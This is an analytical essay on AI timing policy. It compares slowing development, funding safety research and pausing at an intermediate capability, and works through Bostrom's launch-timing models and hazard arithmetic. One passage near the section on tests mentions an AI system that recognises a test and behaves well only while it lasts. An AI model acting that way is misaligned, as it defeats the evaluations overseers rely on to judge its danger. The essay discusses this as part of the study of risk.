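# Slowing AI, funding safety research, or stopping at an intermediate capability: how each changes the chance of a good outcome

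## The three pathways and how each could change the outcome

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence means one that does nearly all of it far better. Several companies are trying to build both, and many people who expect them to succeed think the result could be extremely good or catastrophic. They disagree about how to improve the odds. Some want to slow AI development. Others would put more money, people and computing power into safety research without changing the pace. Still others would let AI advance to a chosen level of capability and keep it there for a time. A government could combine all three, but they work by different mechanisms and fail in different ways.

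### What a good outcome requires

The debate centres on the danger of loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. Alignment research tries to prevent this by finding ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

Keeping control of AI is not enough, though. Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025), writing for Google DeepMind, list misuse, mistakes and structural risks alongside misalignment. Structural risks are harms that arise from how many people, organisations and AI systems interact, with no single one at fault. A perfectly obedient system could still help someone build a biological weapon, or help a small group seize power permanently. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people cannot always leave such problems for later AI systems to solve, so some preparation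 has to happen beforehand.

If advanced AI would cure diseases or make wars less likely, delaying it also harms people who die before it arrives. So a good outcome is one in which humans keep control of AI, nobody uses it for mass harm, no group uses it to entrench its power, and the benefits come soon enough to reach people who need them.

These requirements can conflict. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, supports slowing down when safety requires it. But he worries that international restraint could backfire, mainly because enforcing it could concentrate power dangerously, and also because democracies that restrain themselves could lose ground to authoritarian states. A measure could therefore reduce the risk of losing control of AI and still lower the overall chance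 of a good outcome.

### Slowdown, safety research and the hold

A **slowdown** is any measure that makes a given level of AI capability arrive later than it otherwise would. A pause is a slowdown that halts capability progress for a period. Carlsmith uses the broader term "capability restraint" for slowing, stopping or steering AI development for the sake of safety. He argues for it because safety work takes time, and developers need enough time at each stage to make the next one safe. Some opponents of restraint accept that humanity might need it to survive. Carlsmith says their plan amounts to dying in the scenarios where humanity does need it.

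A company or country that is ahead of its closest rival can slow down by itself and "burn" its lead, which means spending the time it is ahead on safety. The length of the lead limits how long it can do this. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. A longer slowdown requires rivals to slow down as well, through regulation, a treaty or some form of pressure.

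A slowdown can also make the later transition riskier by creating an overhang, a stock of unused chips, data or algorithms that accumulates during a pause and allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a large hardware overhang gives people less opportunity to respond during the transition to superintelligence. It also gives small projects, which are less likely to care about safety, a better chance of achieving it.

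**Safety research** changes how dangerous a given system is, regardless of when it arrives. In an earlier essay, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith describes each developer's capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built so far, and its safety range, the most powerful AI it could build safely. Safety research extends the range and restraint holds back the frontier, both with the aim of keeping the frontier inside the range. Developers also need to know roughly where the range ends, so Carlsmith treats risk evaluation as a separate task. Without it, a developer may stop too late or stay stopped long after it has become safe to continue.

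Research can also reduce the safety tax, the extra cost or delay of building a system safely instead of as fast as possible. A company under pressure from competitors may accept a small tax even if it would refuse a large one. But these benefits all depend on safety productivity, which is how much a month of research reduces the hazard from later systems. Gan points out that nobody has measured it. The research may be weak, it may work on today's systems but fail on their successors, or rivals may ignore it. Some of it may even help people build more capable AI.

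A **hold at an intermediate level** is a pause that begins when AI reaches a chosen capability and lasts until developers meet the conditions for going further. The main reason to advance before stopping is that more capable AI could do much of the safety research. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too few and too slow, and he regards a safe "automated alignment researcher" as an important step toward anything stronger. The public could also keep using existing AI during the hold.

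Stopping at an intermediate capability requires someone to choose the level. *AI breakout time*, a 2026 proposal, is modelled on the nuclear deal that aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. It includes two ways to freeze AI at the existing frontier. Regulators could hold each company at its current level, or they could let slower companies catch up with the leader but go no further. The first option preserves the leader's advantage, so the other companies may not accept it. Carlsmith is wary of planning around one big pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He would prefer restraint to continue at every new level, with realistic standards for permission to move on.

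A hold depends on there being a level of AI that is both capable enough to help a great deal with safety research and safe enough to operate for months or years. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety organisation, doubt that relying on such help is the right approach. Carlsmith attributes to them a strategy of halting frontier AI first and then working to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people can attempt alignment later. If they are right, a hold at a more advanced level would add danger and produce little of the intended knowledge.

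### Direction as well as speed

The outcome can depend on the order in which technologies arrive as well as on how fast they arrive. *Existential risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gave an early statement of differential technological development, Bostrom's term for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones instead of changing the speed of all technologies.

Bostrom based this on a pessimistic view of bans. He argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, preventing it altogether is probably impossible. An imperfect ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on a self-replicating weapon could end humanity. People can still influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. In biotechnology, that would mean promoting vaccines, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long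 as possible. He considered advances that help attack and defence equally to be roughly neutral for security.

Bostrom also put superintelligence among the technologies worth having early. He reasoned that humanity will have to face its dangers eventually, and that a superintelligence could help with the dangers of other technologies, whereas getting advanced nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. This is still one of the better arguments for speed, but it holds only if superintelligence would be about as dangerous whenever it arrives, which people who favour a slowdown deny. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) compares two effects of delay. It gives more time for alignment but leaves the world exposed for longer to threats such as synthetic biology. He argues that delay tends to reduce total risk when the risk from AI is high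 relative to other risks.

Spending more on safety research and favoring some kinds of AI over others, such as narrow tools over systems that pursue goals on their own, are both forms of differential development within AI. AI Impacts, a research group, published a short argument for caution that does not depend on the risk of extinction. The systems people build now shape the ones they build next, so an early choice may determine which of many possible futures follows. If the first roughly human-level AI were an emulation of a human brain, later events would probably differ considerably from those that would follow a language model. Moving at full speed means accepting whichever future can be reached first. How far the effects of early choices persist is an open question, but if they persist at all, a slowdown can give people time to choose among futures as well as to do safety work.

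### Adding up the hazards

State risk builds up with time spent in a given condition, such as operating AI of a given capability. Step risk comes with each advance to a stronger system, however quickly or slowly developers make it, so duration alone is no reason to hurry or to wait. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom and illustrates state risk with asteroids, since one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029.

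Gan explains that this distinction complicates the case for slowing AI, because spreading the same capability gains over more months adds months of state hazard without by itself changing the step hazard. A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues because existing models stay in use.

Hazards can be added together, and probabilities cannot, at least not exactly, because a catastrophe that ends everything happens only once. Cut a period into very short slices. In each slice the chance of surviving is one minus a tiny hazard. Multiply all those chances together and the chance of surviving the whole period comes to e^(−H), where H is the sum of the hazards. So

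probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H).

When H is small, the probability is close to H. For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. As H grows, the probability falls further below it. Gan's example uses the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75 percent chance of catastrophe for a full-speed run, which corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

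As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose the risks that build up over time add a state hazard of 1 percent a year, and the world must take one dangerous step, to superintelligence, with a step hazard of 20 percent.

| Toy scenario | State hazard | Step hazard | H | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait five years, then take the step | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 22% |
| Wait ten years and learn nothing | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 26% |
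| Wait ten years while research halves the step hazard | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 18% |
| Wait five years with research funded well enough to halve the step hazard | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 14% |

Delay helps only if people use the time to reduce the risk. In this example, five extra years in which nobody learns anything raise the chance of catastrophe from 22 to 26 percent. If research during a ten-year wait halves the step hazard, the chance falls to 18 percent. The five extra years add 0.05 of state hazard, so the work done in them lowers the overall risk only if it cuts the step hazard by more than a quarter, from 0.20 to below 0.15.

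The best row combines well-funded research with no extra delay, but it assumes that funding lets researchers do in five years what would otherwise take ten. Some safety work may not speed up that much, because researchers may need to study systems that do not exist yet or watch how a deployed system behaves over a long period.

A hold also changes the sum, because the state hazard depends on which AI is in operation. Suppose developers spend five years as before, then hold for five more at a higher capability where the state hazard is 2 percent a year, and halve the step hazard along the way. The state hazard comes to 0.15 and the step hazard to 0.10, so H is 0.25. This gives the same 22 percent as the first row, so the hold doesn't reduce the risk. It would if the state hazard were lower or research cut the step hazard by more than half. The sum leaves out any step hazard from reaching the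 higher level, which would count against the hold.

### Background risk and whose interests count

Waiting also carries background risk, the yearly chance of death or civilisational catastrophe from causes other than advanced AI. Carlsmith uses about 0.75 percent a year for an individual's death, based on roughly 60 million deaths among 8 billion people, and 0.1 percent a year for an existential catastrophe. Because these figures differ so much, the background risk of waiting depends heavily on whose interests count.

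On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist matter. This favours speed if superintelligence could greatly extend their lives, because their deaths from ordinary causes during a delay count heavily. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later, so the survival of civilisation matters most and delay matters less. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) adopts the person-affecting view to ask how long a wait is worthwhile, though Bostrom wrote in the online discussion of the paper that he would not argue this view is the correct one. Even the person-affecting view does not always favour speed, since, as *Superintelligence 27* notes, people with a reasonable chance of very long lives already have a great deal to lose in a catastrophe.

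The 0.1 percent figure is a guess. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections to Bostrom appear in the same reading-group post, offered a reason to think the danger is larger. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars and have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so some step between a lifeless star and such a civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step still lies ahead, it is probably not an AI that destroys its makers and colonises space, since that would be visible too. Something else, perhaps something that strikes before AI arrives, would have to be destroying civilisations. But the hard step may just as well lie in the past, perhaps at the origin of life, and an AI could destroy a civilisation without colonising space.

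If Carlsmith's figure is about right, five years of background risk add only 0.005 to the sum on the impersonal view, a tenth of what they add in the toy example. Most of the state hazard would then have to come from AI already in operation. That favours slowing early over holding late, unless AI at the later level makes safety research much more productive. Carlsmith also says the background risk may not stay constant, since AI may spread the ability to make biological weapons faster than defences improve. He considers this a reason to pause earlier, if one is going to pause at all.

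### Why the choice became practical in 2026

According to IFP, a US policy think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The following month, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed specific rules, beginning with a mandatory temporary pause that a government could enforce by, for example, making companies use all their computing power to run existing models. Some companies also paused parts of their own work that summer. Governments and companies now had specific measures to accept or refuse, but there was still no agreed estimate of how much a month of delay would change the chance of a good outcome.

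## Models of how long to wait

Even without that estimate, we can calculate how long a delay would be worthwhile for a given rate of progress in safety research, as Bostrom does in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper takes the person-affecting view and ignores what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, simulations and the moral status of digital minds.

He compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation may kill the patient, but the disease will if it is left untreated. A better surgeon may turn up later, which is a reason to wait, though not indefinitely. The comparison with Russian roulette fails, in his view, because someone who refuses to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

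### Launching now or never

The simplest model has two options, to launch superintelligence immediately or never to launch it. Launching means putting it into full use, and Bostrom accepts that in reality there may be no single moment when this happens. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 more years to live. With it, he supposes, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate the average person would live another 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it increases life expectancy when

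(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the threshold rises to 98.6 percent.

Bostrom calls 1,400 years a conservative estimate because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill 20-year-olds. The result depends heavily on superintelligence defeating ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 percent. The model also assumes that the new medicine reaches everyone as soon as the launch succeeds.

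The 97 percent is the highest risk that would be worth taking if the only alternative were never to develop superintelligence. Nobody faces that choice, because superintelligence could also be developed later, and waiting may be better, just as a patient who would rather have a dangerous operation than none may still prefer to have it next year.

### Waiting for safer systems

In the next model the decision-maker chooses the date. Until the launch, people keep dying at a constant rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. Meanwhile safety research reduces the risk of a catastrophic launch by a fixed fraction each year. These are some of the waits that Bostrom finds would give people the longest life expectancy:

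| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Starting risk 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | never launch |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
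| 99% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. When research hardly reduces the risk, people die of ordinary causes during the wait and the launch becomes little safer. If research reduces the risk quickly, the remaining risk is soon too small to justify waiting longer. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the longest wait in the table is 2.6 years, which occurs when the risk halves each year. A wait of several decades requires an extreme starting risk and progress that is slow but still worth waiting for. The longest wait in Bostrom's full table is 58 years, for a 99 percent risk that falls by a thousandth each year.

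In this model, an early launch can be very dangerous. Under the formula in his appendix, humanity should launch when the risk reaches about 3 percent if it is halving each year, 19 percent if it is falling by a tenth a year, and 69 percent if it is falling by a hundredth a year. In the last case, humanity would accept a one-in-three chance of survival because waiting barely improves it.

### A simple stopping rule

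In a simplified version, let P be the risk that a launch ends in catastrophe, and let it fall at a continuous rate g. Let m be the background hazard, the yearly chance of dying from something else first. Suppose life after a successful launch is so valuable that the years before it hardly count.

Now consider waiting a little longer, for a time dt. The launch risk falls by gP dt. In exchange there is a chance m dt of dying before the launch. That only makes a difference if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is m(1 − P) dt. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

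gP > m(1 − P),

and the time to launch is when the two sides are equal, at

P = m / (m + g).

Maximising the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, e^(−mt) × (1 − P), gives the same answer. Bostrom describes an earlier model by Binder (2021) with the same timing condition. Binder weighed the background risk of living without superintelligence against the one-off risk of the transition, and found that the best time to launch is when safety is improving, in proportional terms, as fast as the background hazard accumulates.

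Suppose P starts at 20 percent and g is 10 percent a year. The wait then depends entirely on the background hazard:

| Background hazard a year | Launch when P reaches | Wait | Chance of success if launched now | Chance of success after the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom, individual death) | 20% | none | 80% | 80% |
| 0.75% (Carlsmith, individual death) | 7% | 10.5 years | 80% | 86% |
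| 0.1% (Carlsmith, existential catastrophe) | 1% | 30 years | 80% | 96% |

Bostrom's own table lists a wait of eight months for these numbers, rather than none, because his formula also counts life before the launch and compounds the yearly progress slightly differently.

The first two rows describe the same people, but their hazards differ by a factor of more than three. Bostrom starts from life expectancy. People live about 73 years on average and the median person is a little over 30, so he rounds the average remaining life to 40 years, which implies a constant hazard of 1/40 per year. Carlsmith starts from the roughly 60 million deaths a year, which agrees with Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year.

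Both figures can come from good data because real death rates rise with age. Most people alive today are young enough that they will probably die decades from now. A constant rate of 2.5 percent spreads those later deaths evenly over time, so it gets the length of a life about right but roughly triples deaths in the next few years. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's figure is too high by enough to matter, though he says he has not fully traced the difference.

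Carlsmith's number is better for a delay of a few years. Over a longer delay it becomes too low, because the people alive today grow older. A constant death rate of 0.75 percent a year would give them another 133 years on average. If their death rate had risen to 1 percent by launch, the wait in the second row would still be about 8 years, instead of 10.5.

Freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later would also lower the hazard. Carlsmith doubts this changes much, because even a 50 percent chance of revival would only halve the hazard, and he thinks the real chance is well below that.

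Under this rule, completed safety research brings the best launch date forward by lowering the starting risk. It doesn't make the launch safer, because the risk at which to launch depends only on m and g. With Carlsmith's individual hazard, halving the starting risk from 20 to 10 percent still leads to a launch at 7 percent risk, but about seven years sooner, which benefits people who would have died in those years.

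Faster research makes the launch earlier and safer. If the rate at which research reduces risk doubles to 20 percent a year, the wait falls from 10.5 to 8.6 years and the risk at launch falls from 7 to 3.6 percent. This raises a living person's chance of a good outcome from 86 to about 90 percent. Some delay is still needed, so the model gives no reason to choose between delay and research.

McAleese compared the size of the AI risk with that of other risks. The stopping rule also depends on how fast the AI risk is falling. In this simple version, even a 90 percent risk is no reason to wait if nothing is reducing it. The problem is harder if the decision-maker does not know how fast the risk is falling.

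### Impatience, quality of life and risk aversion

The basic model values a year of life in the year 3000 the same as a year now. Bostrom relaxes this assumption with a discount rate, which makes people care less about a year of life the further away it is. At 3 percent a year, the life expectancy of someone who survives the launch of superintelligence is worth about 33 present years, and life without superintelligence is worth about 18. The first is now less than twice the second, down from 35 times without discounting, so people should accept less risk to the lives they already have.

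Bostrom then supposes that life after the launch is twice as good as life now, which makes people more eager again. Finally, he adds risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, even with a small bonus for winning. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics of how quickly the value of extra years falls off, in which utility grows as the 0.74th power of discounted life. Someone with this utility function would accept an even bet on their life only if winning made it about two and a half times as long. The curvature of utility also matters a great deal in the economist Charles Jones's models of AI and growth.

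With a starting risk of 50 percent, the waits change as follows. Each row keeps the assumptions of the row above it.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
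| Risk aversion | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

People with quite different values should agree on a wait of three to four years if research is fast. If it is slow, the recommended wait ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on preferences about which people reasonably differ. Bostrom concludes that these refinements do not overturn his basic result. That conclusion is fair when research is fast, but less so when it is slow.

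A higher discount rate can also bring the launch forward if life afterwards would be much better than life now, because impatient people want that better life sooner. But with a 3 percent discount rate and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching at a risk above about 34 percent. Above that level, waiting would improve the chance of reaching that future faster than death and impatience reduced its value.

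The launch is somewhat safer with risk aversion, but still unsafe. In the bottom row, the risk of catastrophe at launch is 48 percent if progress is 1 percent a year, 21 percent if it is 10 percent, and 4 percent if it is 50 percent.

### A short pause once AGI exists

The modelling so far assumes that safety progress happens at a constant rate, but Bostrom expects the rate to jump when AGI arrives. In Phase 1, before AGI exists, researchers work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. In Phase 2 they have the actual system and can run it in closed environments, look for ways it fails, and use it to help with the research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a safety windfall. The burst fades as researchers solve the easier problems, so he divides Phase 2 into four stages.

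The table shows one of his schedules. The last column shows how a risk that starts at 20 percent when AGI arrives would change.

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 13.9% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |
| 2d | unlimited | 2% | continues to fall slowly |

The first 1.3 years remove almost half the starting risk, and the next five years remove about another eighth of it. If AGI were available today, the best pause on this schedule would last 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent or more. These pause lengths assume the discount rate, quality of life and risk aversion in the bottom row of the previous table.

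These waits end exactly when a stage ends, so the assumed lengths of the stages largely determine how long the pause should be. If stage 2c brought 10 percent progress a year instead of 5, the pause for a 50 percent starting risk would grow from 1.3 years to 4.1. Researchers plausibly learn more from a real system than from guesses about it, but Bostrom has no data for the particular rates. The recommendation of a brief pause depends on progress slowing soon after AGI arrives.

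Bostrom also works out what happens if people can speed up Phase 1, the period before AGI. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years, the starting risk is 50 percent, and research reduces the risk by 5 percent a year until AGI arrives. The best plan is to get AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it, which is 3.7 years earlier than the launch would come with no acceleration or pause. With a starting risk of 80 percent, the launch should come 2.2 years later than that default. Bostrom summarises the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly to AGI and then slow down before putting it into full use.

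Pausing once AGI exists is a way of stopping at an intermediate capability. It requires that people can stop at that point and experiment on the system for months without an accident or a theft. Bostrom considers this pause easier to choose than an earlier slowdown, because technical difficulty and competition largely determine when AGI arrives, while company leaders or governments may, in some scenarios, be able to decide how long to hold it back. He also thinks a small change in the length of the pause would probably matter more than a similar change in the arrival date.

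The best pause would be shorter in a more dangerous world, for example if systems close to AGI pushed rival powers towards war. If the death rate doubled when AGI arrived, the best pause for a 20 percent starting risk would fall from 1.3 years to about six and a half months.

Better medicine would lengthen the pause. If the death rate fell to the level that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, the pause for an 80 percent starting risk would grow from 6.3 years to 18, or to 34 with a lower discount rate. Bostrom says that if people became confident, even before treatments arrived, that age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, since most of them could expect to live to see it. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a serious gap because progress against ageing without superintelligence would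 remove much of the reason for haste.

### Letting tests decide the date

In these models the decision-maker knows how dangerous the system is. But in Bostrom's last model, developers don't know this. The risk when AGI arrives could be any of seven values between 1 and 99 percent, all equally likely, and safety work then reduces it on the four-stage schedule. Each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, developers test the system, which fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. After each result they revise their estimate of the risk and either launch or keep working.

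A single test separates terrible systems from tolerable ones fairly well. The seven starting values average 50 percent. If developers ran a test on the first day, a pass would lower the average to about 20 percent and a failure would raise it to about 80 percent. But a system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight times in ten, so a single test does little to distinguish between them.

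Bostrom compares this policy with the best date that someone could fix in advance, given the same initial uncertainty. Times run from the arrival of AGI:

| Scenario | Fixed date | Risk at fixed date | Average launch with tests | Average risk with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI now, 5% progress a year in stage 2c | 3.9 years | 22.9% | 5.1 years | 20.6% |
| AGI now, 10% progress a year in stage 2c | 6.3 years | 15.4% | 4.2 years | 16.9% |
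| AGI in 5 years, 10% progress a year until then | 1.5 years | 15.1% | 3.0 years | 11.5% |
| AGI in 20 years, 10% progress a year until then | 3.6 months | 4.2% | 3 months | 4.2% |

In every scenario, responding to the tests gives a higher expected utility than keeping to a fixed launch date, because developers can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In the second scenario they launch two years sooner on average, at a slightly higher risk. In the third they wait longer and launch at a lower risk. The gains are small, at most 3.6 percent, which Bostrom attributes partly to his assumption that tests are rare and insensitive.

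Real tests could be less reliable than those in Bostrom's model, which does not account for an AI system that recognises a test and behaves well only while it lasts. Such a system would pass however dangerous it was. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. Still, the model is a good argument against announcing the length of a pause in advance, because a six-month pause ends after six months whatever researchers have found.

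### The 97 percent objection and people not yet born

The best launch date differs from person to person, even among people alive today. Bostrom expects those who are old, ill or poor to gain from an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore make the best date earlier. He rejects the view that people who reach about 70 have had a full life and gain little from more years, which would be a strong reason to launch later. He argues that old age seems less worth prolonging mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

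A stronger objection, raised in online discussion of the paper, starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk of catastrophe can also represent the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. On that reading, a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would consider the second option monstrous, and anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because 3 percent of humanity could rebuild, while extinction is permanent.

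Bostrom replied that the go/no-go model shows only that, on the stated assumptions, a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97 percent, not that such a risk is acceptable. The later models add some of what it leaves out. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue. A lottery gives everyone the same chance but produces extremely unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians object to in themselves.

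The first reply is correct about the simple model, but the objection also applies to the later models, at whatever risk remains at launch. In the delay model, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, people launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32 percent. The distinction between killing people and allowing progress is also weaker than it sounds, since someone has to decide to launch the system. The point about inequality does distinguish the two deals, but it makes the lottery look worse without making the gamble look better.

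Other critics objected to leaving out future people altogether, because many existing people want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue. Even an analysis of what existing people want should therefore give some weight to what happens after them. Bostrom thinks the effects of affection for relatives roughly cancel out, since old people may accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while young people may want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents. But this covers only relatives who are alive now, not a wish for there to be people in 200 years.

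In the discussion he defended the narrower approach as one component of a more complex view, comparing it to a caucus in a parliament of moral theories. He also argued that governments act more as if they care about their living citizens than as if they are neutral between all possible people. His critics agreed that governments favour the living, but replied that this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critics have the stronger argument, because a little concern for the future is enough to change the result.

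One reader reran Bostrom's delay model for people who would sacrifice a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the model gives a wait of 9.4 years and a launch risk of 19 percent on purely selfish grounds. If people give up a tenth of their expected lifespan, they can wait almost 20 years, and the risk falls to about 6 percent. Near the date that is best on selfish grounds, further delay harms the living only slightly, so a small sacrifice can greatly reduce the risk of extinction.

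Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for later work, but he notes that his 2003 paper showed that even very long delays could be best on the impersonal view if they lower existential risk. His results are most useful as an estimate of how much people alive now would lose from a delay. They are not enough to decide how long to wait if one also cares about what happens after those people's lifetimes.

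Carlsmith considers it a glaring moral omission to ignore future people when deciding how long to wait. He also doubts that the models describe what living people want for themselves. On these models, a self-interested person should be almost wholly preoccupied with surviving until superintelligence arrives. People don't live like that, and he isn't convinced that they are making a mistake.

### How much delay is worthwhile

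All these models assume that a single decision-maker can set the launch date. Bostrom lists many ways a real pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that comes too early may persuade people that pausing is pointless, so they refuse to pause again when it would help. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military programmes. A temporary pause could also become permanent, because the people with the power to end it may always be fairly young and healthy, and each new group may have its own reasons to wait a little longer.

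He finds it relatively attractive for a front-runner to use up its lead by delaying, since such a delay needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. A tightly enforced global ban could last much longer, but it carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent. For these reasons, he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Carlsmith first sets such problems aside and asks how much delay would be worthwhile if restraint applied to everyone, sensible people could start and stop it, and it had no side effects beyond the delay. He assumes that safe superintelligence would eliminate the background risk to both individuals and civilisation. Another year of delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future people get. He thinks research could easily achieve that for several years,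 though maybe not for decades. He concludes that at least a few years of delay would be worthwhile, and possibly many more.

The stopping rule can be used to check this. If the risk starts at 20 percent and research reduces it by 10 percent a year in relative terms, the first year of delay removes about 1.9 percentage points of risk, well above both of Carlsmith's thresholds. At the same starting risk, he would be wrong that delay is worthwhile for people alive today if research reduced the risk by less than 3 percent a year, and wrong that it is worthwhile for civilisation as a whole if the reduction were less than 0.4 percent a year. With Bostrom's higher death rate, research would have to reduce the risk by more than 10 percent a year for any delay to be worthwhile.

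The case for a few years of ideal delay is strong for anyone who gives real weight to future people. It is weaker, but still good, for someone who counts only people alive today and uses the actual death rate. It fails if safety research is close to useless or if the starting risk is already very low.

Carlsmith mainly worries that the background risk might rise during the pause. He also warns that the years after safe superintelligence arrives may still be dangerous. In that case, hurrying towards it would help less than the models assume, which would favour a longer wait.

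For the same reason, he criticises some supporters of restraint, who sometimes treat it as worthwhile even when the risk from AI is 1 percent or less, without asking how fast that risk is falling. Some would also require a formal proof of safety, or an extremely broad consensus, before development resumes. Suppose the risk from AI has fallen to 1 percent and keeps falling by 10 percent a year, while other existential risks stay at 0.1 percent a year. The AI risk would take another 23 years to reach 0.1 percent. Waiting that long would remove 0.9 percentage points of AI risk but add about 2.3 points of other existential risk.

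## Models of growth, risk and safety spending

Bostrom and Carlsmith take the rate of safety progress as given. Growth economists try to explain it, and one explanation is that safety depends partly on wealth, because rich societies spend more on protecting lives. If so, slowing the economy could delay the protection as well as the danger.

### The time of perils

In Charles Jones's 2016 growth model, inventors can work on technology that raises consumption or on technology that saves lives. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their well-being, and another year of life becomes worth more to them. It can then be best to slow growth or redirect invention towards safety.

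Leopold Aschenbrenner extended this model to existential risk in a 2019 draft. He assumed that a larger economy is more dangerous and that spending on safety reduces the danger. With moderate parameters, risk rises and then falls as society gets richer, like the Kuznets curve for pollution. He suggested that people today may be living in a "time of perils", an idea associated with Carl Sagan, in which they can already destroy themselves but aren't yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth makes each year more dangerous but may still be worthwhile because it reduces the number of dangerous years. However, Aschenbrenner also found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and safety research soon runs into diminishing returns.

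Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a simpler model that has no spending decisions. Each level of technology, A, carries a yearly hazard, δ(A). The total hazard from a level is its yearly hazard multiplied by the time spent there, and that time is shorter when technology moves faster. Adding up all the levels gives

H = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA,

where dA/dt is the speed of progress. If society doubles its speed through a dangerous range, it halves the hazard from that range. This is the earlier point about state hazard, applied to technology as a whole.

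Suppose the time of perils lasts 100 years at a hazard of 0.5 percent a year, and the world is safe afterwards. The cumulative hazard, H, is 0.5, and the chance of catastrophe is 39 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, the period lasts 50 years and the chance falls to 22 percent. If technology stops for good during this period, the hazard never ends and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in disaster.

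The model provides a strong argument against a permanent halt but a weak one against a temporary pause. In the same example, a ten-year pause in the middle of the perilous period raises the chance of catastrophe from 39 to 42 percent. An earlier pause, while the hazard is still 0.1 percent a year, raises it only to 40 percent. A modest gain in safety during those ten years would offset either increase.

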